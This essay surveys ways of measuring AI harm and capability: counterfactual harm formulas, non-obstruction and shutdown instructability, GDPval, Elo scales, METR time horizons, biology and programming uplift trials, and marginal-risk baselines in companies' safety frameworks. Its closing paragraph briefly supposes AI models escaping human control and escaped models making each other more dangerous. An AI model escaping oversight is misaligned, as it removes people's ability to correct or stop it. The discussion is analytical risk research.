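*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula, and starts with a medical example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The table shows what happens to 100 patients, assuming that whether a treatment cures or kills a patient is unrelated to whether that patient would have recovered without it.

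| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | – | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments save 80 patients, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues compare the actual action with a default action, which here is no treatment. If the patient's actual outcome is $y$, the harm is

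$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(y^* \mid \text{what happened})\,\max\big(0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\big),$$

where $y^*$ is a possible outcome of the default action and $U$ is how good an outcome is for the patient. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the average harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an algorithm that maximises survival can't tell them apart. One that also subtracts a multiple of the harm will choose treatment 1.

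The ten harmful deaths don't show up in an ordinary trial, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. In a trial of treatment 2, 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients would survive, which is consistent with anything from 0 to 20 harmful deaths per hundred patients. Narrowing that range requires a causal model of how the treatment works, and the estimate of harm is only as reliable as the model.

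Adding a fixed penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would not remove the need for a causal model. If a new strain of the disease made treatment 1 the one that killed patients who would have recovered, the penalty would favour the wrong treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that the same problem affects any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Provided that outcomes matter enough to the person, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective recommend a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would be less harmful and at least as good for the person on average. Retraining after the change doesn't prevent this.

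The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely. Explicitly subtracting harm avoids the problem in every environment, but only if the algorithm has the right causal model and default action.

Avoiding harm is also different from avoiding risk. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, and if it is averse enough, it cancels the investment. It treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant, with harm measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return, and makes the trade if its aversion is strong enough.

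Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A lower dose could cut the estimated harm by 90% while reducing the benefit to symptoms by only 2%. The 90% figure describes harm within the model, not harm that doctors have measured in patients.

### When something else would have done the damage

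The simple comparison gives a strange answer when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just as a rebel group is about to kill the residents. The refugees would have died anyway, so by the simple comparison the drone didn't harm them. Philosophers call this *preemption*. An AI company relies on the same feature of the comparison when it defends a dangerous release by arguing that a rival would have released something similar.

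Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by letting the user of the formula ignore some of an act's effects. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. To find the direct harm, they imagine that Alice doesn't steal the clubs and that Eve still steals nothing, as actually happened. Bob would then still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

But someone has to decide whether to count an action's total effect or only its direct effect. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect in the first, so Alice harmed Bob, and the total effect in the second, so she didn't. Both verdicts are plausible, but their formula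 doesn't determine which effect to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets people tailor the result, and want a principled way to choose.

The opposite difficulty is that comparing against what would have happened otherwise can count ordinary failures to benefit someone as harm. If Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but she hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach this verdict by making "no gift" the default action. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them is harmful. The physical events can be identical in both cases, and the verdicts differ only because Alice owes Bob the clubs in the second.

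### A default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions. The person ends up below the default level $d$, and the act, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. If $u(o)$ is the value of the actual outcome and $u(o')$ that of the better one, then

$$u(o) < d \quad\text{and}\quad u(o) < u(o').$$

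Their test for causation allows us to hold other facts fixed as they actually were, much as Richens and colleagues do with Eve. The rebels didn't kill the refugees. If we hold that fixed and suppose the drone drops no bomb, the refugees live, so the drone harmed them.

The default level distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. Beckers and colleagues compare a customer in the United States who leaves no tip with one in a European country where waiters don't expect one. Both waiters lose the same amount, but only the American waiter falls below the default, because tips make up much of a waiter's income in the United States. So only the American waiter is harmed.

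The verdict can also depend on which options were available. For example, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. An alert would give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to respond, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him much more severely. If the default is that Bob isn't injured, the car harmed him. But it didn't *strictly* harm him if its only alternative was to do nothing, because that would have been worse. Bob says that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the alert counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle this dispute, but Bob and the manufacturer can use it to identify exactly where they disagree.

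The default level brings a fixed level back into a definition meant to compare outcomes. It also has to reflect what people expect or what others owe them. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing it. They accept that reasonable people may disagree, and they consider this flexibility a strength.

A fixed level can also hide harm to people who end up at or above it. Richens and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has $1. Alice steals it, and Eve then takes pity on him and replaces it. If Bob's default is $1, he ends up at the default, so by this definition Alice's theft harmed nobody. Setting the default above $1 would avoid this result, but it is hard to see why Bob should expect more money than he had.

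Measuring harm against a default action can miss harm that the default itself causes. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action is no different from it, so the measured harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues think this is clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that a question about the harm done by the drug calls for a comparison with no drug, whatever the doctor was supposed to do. The reply seems right, but it means that the amount of harm in the same death depends on whether the question is about the drug or the doctor. A hospital that tells an AI system to minimise harm has to specify which it means.

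### What people could achieve with the AI on and off

Most of these definitions of harm need to know what is good for the person. In 2020 Alexander Turner, who had worked on attainable utility preservation, proposed a standard that needs only a range of goals that people might have. An AI system is *non-obstructive* if turning it on doesn't reduce what people could achieve for any goal in the range. If $V_P$ is how well people would do at goal $P$ if they pursued it, then

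$$V_P(\text{on}) \;\ge\; V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in the range.}$$

This is dominance across goals instead of tasks. In the invented example below, a town can switch on one of two AI systems. The figures show how much of each goal the residents could achieve if they pursued it.

| Goal | AI off | Builder | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| More homes | 30% | 95% | 50% |
| A larger forest | 30% | 10% | 40% |
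| Less debt | 30% | 20% | 45% |

Builder puts up homes regardless of what the residents want. It raises the average across the three goals from 30% to about 42%, but it is obstructive because a town that wanted less debt or a forest would be worse off. Adviser helps with whichever goal the residents choose, so nobody has to know their choice in advance.

Turner offered non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want AI systems they can correct, not as a rule for a system to follow. If people can still change course, a mistake about their goals needn't be permanent. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction alongside a related property, shutdown instructability. They show that a system with the latter property shuts down when appropriate, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user.

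The range of goals can't include everything, because every AI system obstructs the goal that nobody ever turns one on, and most people would want a system to obstruct someone whose goal is torture. Somebody therefore has to decide which goals deserve protection. A system can pass while blocking what a minority wants if the range is narrow, but widening it can let a single odd goal rule out a system that helps with all the others. For example, an improved Adviser would fail if it raised every other goal to 90% but lowered one from 30% to 29.9%. Turner allows a small loss, which fixes this case but requires deciding how small.

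The comparison also depends on how skilled people are. If $V_P$ is calculated as if people never make mistakes, a system passes even if it leaves them where one ordinary mistake would be disastrous. A realistic estimate has to include the mistakes people would make with and without the system.

It is also unclear what would happen with the system off. People might turn on a similar one, and the comparison would then be between two AI systems. If they would otherwise turn on one that kills everyone, a system that kills everyone would count as obstructing nothing. Turner suggests imagining what people could reasonably achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month or a year. This excludes the strangest cases, but it also excludes slow changes, including growing dependence on the system.

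Suppose a hospital can treat 100 patients a day, and an AI system raises this to 150. Over five years the staff forget how to work without it, and on their own they could treat only 40. The system then deteriorates, and the hospital treats only 60. Turning the system off would reduce that number further, so the system does not count as harmful when compared with turning it off that day, even though the hospital treats 40 fewer patients a day than it did before the system arrived.

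The hospital could keep its original 100 patients as a permanent baseline, but this is the starting-state baseline, so a fall caused by budget cuts or a new disease would count as harm done by the system. The fairest comparison may be with a similar hospital that never adopted the system, for as long as one exists. Switching the system off for a day would show how dependent the staff have become, but not how well they could do without it after a year of retraining.

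## Measuring AI against human performance

Researchers can compare an AI with a person by hiring someone and giving both the same work. They can observe this baseline directly, whereas they have to imagine a world without the AI. They must still choose whom to hire and what to measure. Some ask judges whether they prefer the AI's work to a professional's. Others time people on the tasks an AI can do, or test how much better people work with an AI than without one.

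### Judging finished work side by side

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, compares models with professionals at office work. It covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total earnings among those that are at least 60% computer work. GPT-4o classified which tasks counted as computer work. The 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

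Professionals with at least four years in the job, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a design file. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published comparisons use only 220, five for each occupation.

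Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the products without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model tried every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its products as good as the professional's or better. That score is from October 2025, and every model in the comparison has since had successors, so it is now more useful as an example of how the measure works than as evidence of what AI can do.

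The 47.6% counts a tie as a success, which makes the number harder to read than it seems. These invented records show why.

| Per 100 comparisons with a professional | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus ties | Ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 3 | 52 | 48 | 46.5 |
| Model B | 8 | 40 | 52 | 48 | 28 |
| An equally good colleague | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 50 |

Models A and B have the same headline score, although A often beats the professional and B hardly ever does. A model as good as the professional would score above 50% if there were any ties, because the score counts ties as well as wins. If graders call a share $t$ of comparisons a tie, two equally good workers each win or tie $(1+t)/2$ of the time, which is 60% when a fifth are ties.

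A win rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse one piece of work is than another. An accountant can have a good win rate against a colleague by producing slightly tidier reports 60% of the time, even if 1% of the accountant's reports bankrupt the client.

The results also depend on the graders. Two human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with human graders nearly as often, at 66%. Graders could also sometimes guess what had produced a document, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

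Some of the models' losses were easy to fix. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues used a general prompt telling the model to check its work and look at the pages it produced, the squares disappeared and graders preferred the model's work 5 percentage points more often. The first score therefore understated the model's capability, and nobody knows how much an even better prompt would have added.

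GDPval compares models with professionals on tasks where the request contains all the relevant information, there is no client to question, and nobody asks for revisions. Models did worse in an experiment that gave them less context. The claim that a model matches professionals on GDPval is therefore much narrower than the claim that it could replace the professionals who wrote the tasks.

### Scales without a zero

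GDPval's win rate has no ceiling, because a stronger model can take the professional's place as the reference. But if testers keep changing the reference, they need a way to put all the results on one scale. Chess players have used one for decades. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the chance that player $A$ beats player $B$ depends on their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

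A 200-point lead in Elo rating gives a 76% chance of winning. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. A rating of 1,500 means nothing until someone chooses an anchor, such as a particular model that always has a rating of 1,000.

The choice of anchor affects how ratings change over time. Suppose a website fixes the average rating of all its models at 1,000, and one model is rated 1,100. If new models raise the average strength by 200 points, that model's rating drops to 900 even though the model hasn't changed. If the website instead fixed the rating of one old model, the 1,100 rating would stay the same.

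Tests with questions instead of opponents have the same problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use a standard model of this kind, in which the chance $p$ that AI system $j$ solves task $i$ depends on the system's ability $\alpha_j$ and the task's difficulty $\theta_i$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i.$$

Ability and difficulty are not observed directly, and the data determine their scale only up to a shift and a stretch. Adding 5 to every ability and $5/\beta$ to every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling every difficulty and halving $\beta$.

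The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses this approach to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. The index has no outside anchor. Nguyen and Fithian regard this as a tradeoff because the index can include almost any benchmark, but its units are harder to interpret.

Some important claims about AI capability need no anchor such as human performance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities have lately advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that Anthropic's gains on the Epoch index fit this estimate. Shifting or stretching the index would not change the ratio of two rates. But "this model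 is twice as capable" would be meaningless, because adding 1,000 to every Epoch score would turn 75 and 150 into 1,075 and 1,150.

The claim about speed assumes that a point gained near the top of the scale is worth the same as a point gained lower down. In the formula above, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success on every task by the same factor. This gives equal gains a clear meaning, but people who ask how fast AI is improving may have a different one in mind.

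A single number per system also can't always represent the results of head-to-head comparisons. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 70% of comparisons. The best-fitting Elo ratings for the three are equal, so they wrongly predict a 50% win rate for every pair.

### Human time as a unit

METR anchors its scale to how long people take. Its *time horizon* for a model is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a given chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do a task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It runs each model on the task six times. It then fits a curve to the model's chance of success $p$ on a task that takes people time $t$:

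$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t.$$

The 50% horizon is $t = 2^{a/b}$, where the right-hand side is zero. For a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and $b = 0.6$, the curve gives these chances of success.

| Time a person needs | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The same model's 80% horizon is only 24 minutes. That figure is more useful to someone who needs reliable work than the two-hour figure, which shows what is becoming possible.

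A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have about a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR rated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

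*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimates below come from a later, larger set of 228 tasks. Most of these estimates appear in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last appears in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

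| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to measure it. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, was the first model with a time horizon above 16 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and that METR stopped giving precise estimates beyond that point.

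METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them for a November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

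### Whose time

The people METR times are skilled. Most went to one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. But they start each task without already knowing the project. Someone who did know it would be faster, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs. A two-hour task is better understood as one that takes a new hire two hours.

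Other choices make the human times too short. For example, METR averages only the successful attempts. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in three hours, and two give up after eight. METR would record three hours. Counting the failures as eight hours each would raise the geometric mean to 4.9 hours, and any model that solved the task would get credit for a longer one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also starts from the fact that METR times only those who succeed, and compares models with METR's human baselines.

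*WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let people use AI on RE-Bench, a group of machine learning research tasks. AI help makes people faster, so the same model gets a shorter time horizon. The WeirdML analysis instead specifies a typical AI researcher working without AI, and warns that its horizons aren't directly comparable with METR's.

METR measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and estimated the times for the other 26.

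These problems affect the trend less than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Doubling every human time adds one to $\log_2 t$ for every task, and, as with Elo ratings, this constant cancels when comparing two models. It wouldn't cancel if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

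The choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Although the models themselves had not changed, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half.

### Whether an hour is always an hour

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the data. Their estimate is close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks in the set are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical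 on METR's chart.

Their estimates predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the method they started from did, on all twelve measures they tried. They also plotted the models' abilities without converting them into human time, and after rescaling, the plot almost exactly matched METR's original chart. So the models' ability on these tasks seems to have risen steadily, but part of what METR's chart shows may not strictly be human time.

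This matters more as horizons get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why month-long tasks should follow the same pattern as hour-long ones. Time horizons could again grow quickly, this time from a week to a month, without models becoming much more capable, or models could make real progress while their time horizons barely grow.

Human time isn't a good unit for every kind of work either. Nguyen and Fithian report that on METR's video-understanding tasks, the time people need had little connection with whether AI succeeded. Some tasks that take people very little time are hard for machines, and vice versa.

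### From sampled tasks to real work

METR built its original tasks so that a computer could check the answers. Models train heavily on tasks like these because a training program can reward right answers automatically. METR found that models' results drop substantially when a person judges the whole piece of work, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

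The November update tested this by giving tasks that need judgement to the same generation of models that can finish a week's programming. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

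In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal research work. Using 80% horizons, he converts models' scores on the Epoch index into METR's units. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the conversion, which extends into a range where METR had few tasks. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, and it would be surprising if the conversion explained all of it. The messiness of real work probably explains a good part of the gap.

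Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six have the highest scores on Epoch's own index, but the index only compares models with one another, so a model can score highest without meeting that standard.

Performance on a sample of tasks supports conclusions about similar tasks, but it is hard to know which tasks are similar. Abilities that go together in people, such as those measured by the ten component scores for general intelligence, do not always go together in a model. For example, a model may be excellent at writing code but useless at deciding which code is worth writing.

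### Giving people the model

A model's score may also be a poor guide to how much it helps someone. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than a control group does without it. Uplift has mattered most in biology, because of the fear that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Leading models already do better than experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting.

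In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. Everyone worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

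| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. On the main question, the models gave no significant advantage, and the group that had them did slightly worse.

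This is weak evidence that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be to models more than doubling it.

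The smaller steps are more informative. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It put the advantage on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For beginners using models from mid-2025, a modest benefit seems likely and a very large one unlikely. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models available in late 2026 are much stronger.

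The same models outscored experts on written tests but gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. One reason is that experts write the questions in a written test, while a beginner has to work out what to ask and then can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the people who used them ordered materials sooner but chose correctly no more often. Another reason is that a lot of laboratory skill is manual and visual. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

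Uplift depends on the control group as much as on the model. Growing cells with only the internet was much easier than the researchers had expected, which left less room for the models to help. Without the internet, the control group would presumably have done worse, and the same models would have looked more useful. AI companies also have to choose what to compare against when they set a baseline for risk.

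### Programmers who won't work without AI

The other well-known uplift trials studied programmers, and they show how a trial can lose its control group. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on their own open-source projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

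METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results with a warning not to rely on them (METR, 2026). For the original developers, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the new developers, the reduction was 4% (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

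More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could do in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks on which he couldn't use AI.

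METR had cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which might explain some of their reluctance. From its interviews and surveys, METR concluded that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut was a lesser one. It also thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

A minority of tasks can still account for most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and two that take twenty hours each. AI shortens the small tasks by 5% and the large ones by 90%.

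| | Average saving per task | Total hours by hand | Total hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 22% | 56 | 19.2 |
| Without the two large tasks | 5% | 16 | 15.2 |

If the developer holds back the two large tasks, the trial measures a saving of 5%, even though AI has cut the developer's hours by about two-thirds. METR therefore treats its estimate as a probable lower bound. It couldn't say how much higher the true figure was, and the developers' own impressions are not a reliable guide, since they were wrong about the direction of the effect in the first trial.

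Time per task was also becoming a less meaningful measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken them. Others chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI, or used it to write more documentation and tests, so their times with and without AI were no longer for the same work.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks so that people can't hold back the ones they dread. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would address the selection of tasks but make recruiting even harder, because half the developers would have to give up AI.

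Higher pay can't solve every problem with measuring how people perform without AI. People who have used AI every day for two years may be out of practice, like the hospital staff who forgot how to work without their system. People who have never used it will increasingly be unusual in other ways. In 2025, the laboratory trial could still block AI tools for two months, and only four of the 76 people in its control group admitted to using any.

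### When no person can do better

All these measures get worse in different ways as AI gets better. If a chess program wins all 1,000 games against the world champion, one can be 95% confident that its chance of failing to win a game is below about 0.3%, which means a lead of at least 1,000 Elo points. But the lead could be 3,000 points, and no number of further wins would put an upper limit on it. To find out how strong the program is, someone has to test it against other programs. A person can still anchor the bottom of the scale if a chain of weaker programs connects that person to the program being tested.

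Side-by-side judging requires a judge who can recognise better work. When two legal opinions are both better than the grader could have written, the grader may choose the one with the clearer layout. Layout already had some effect on the results in GDPval, where Claude did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy.

Human time works better as a measure at first. A time horizon describes the length of tasks, so a model can have a horizon of a month even if it works faster than any person. But timing people on long tasks takes a lot of work. METR typically gets about four attempts at each task. At that rate, timing a hundred month-long tasks would take about 33 years of professional work, and models would have improved long before the last result came in. If no person has completed a task, such as a proof that only an AI has found, there is no human time to measure.

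Horsepower began as a similar unit. James Watt rated steam engines by the number of horses they could replace, and engines soon became stronger than any team of horses. The unit remained useful because Watt had fixed one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, so engineers could rate engines without testing more horses. An hour of a programmer's work has no such fixed definition yet, and the same work is taking less time as programmers hand more of it to AI.

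## Judging a model's risk against other models

In the laboratory trial of beginners, the measured benefit of AI depended on what the control group could use. AI companies have the same problem when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A model's marginal risk is the difference between two levels of *absolute risk*, the total risk of serious harm:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{risk with the model} - \text{risk in the baseline}.$$

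Suppose a well-funded group is trying to make a biological weapon, and its chance of success depends on the best AI it can get. These figures are invented.

| Best AI the group can use | Chance of success | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% | 3.0 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 1.2% | 2.8 points |
| The company's previous model | 3.0% | 1.0 point |
| A competitor's model | 3.9% | 0.1 points |
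| The company's new model | 4.0% | – |

The company could truthfully report that its new model adds 3 percentage points to the group's chance of success, or that it adds 0.1. The group's chance with the new model is 4% either way.

A government deciding how much to worry about AI-assisted weapons needs to compare a model's risk with the risk in a world without modern AI, but that world is getting harder to observe as fewer people work without AI. A fixed year such as 2023 is a more practical baseline, because testers can still run some models from that year and the standard doesn't loosen as newer models come out. A company's own previous model is the easiest baseline to test against, since the company can examine both models in full. But if the previous model was already too dangerous, a new one that is only slightly worse is too dangerous as well.

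A competitor's model is the most contested baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They mention a partial precedent in biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories face much stricter regulation than AI companies do.

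### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

If users can get the help a company refuses them from a competitor's model, the company may conclude that its own safeguards cost money and prevent no harm. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

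| Company | How other models could affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Could lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Could relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
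| Meta (February 2025) | Treats a model as critically dangerous only if the harmful scenario would not occur without it |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Meta's test has the same weakness as the simplest definition of harm. If two companies' models could each enable an attack, neither counts as critical. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

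Anthropic and OpenAI justified their provisions by arguing that lower safeguards would add little risk in these circumstances. To check this, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would leave the total risk roughly unchanged. None of the frameworks explained how a company would do this.

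Judging a competitor's capabilities is difficult because companies struggle to judge their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's published results may also be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Its safeguards are just as hard to assess, because companies keep some secret and apply others before release, when outsiders can't see them. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to overestimate a competitor's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards, because both mistakes would help justify weakening the company's own safeguards.

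Even with perfect information, the total risk may rise when a company lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and one in ten succeeds with the competitor's weakly protected model, but only one in a hundred with the company's well-protected one. If everyone knows about the competitor's model and can easily switch to it, ten people succeed whatever the company does. But if only 20 use the competitor's model and the other 80 use the company's, the expected number of successes is 2.8, and it rises to 10 if the company lowers its safeguards. Two weakly protected models may also be more dangerous than one, because people can combine their strengths.

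The argument is weaker still for accidents. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users gives life-threatening medical advice to one user in a million, and a competitor's chatbot gives it to one in 100,000. If the first company relaxes its safeguards to the competitor's level, the number of its users who get such advice rises from 500 to 5,000, and the competitor's users are no safer. The risk that a model escapes human control also adds up across models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. Williams and colleagues also warn that escaped models could make each other more dangerous.

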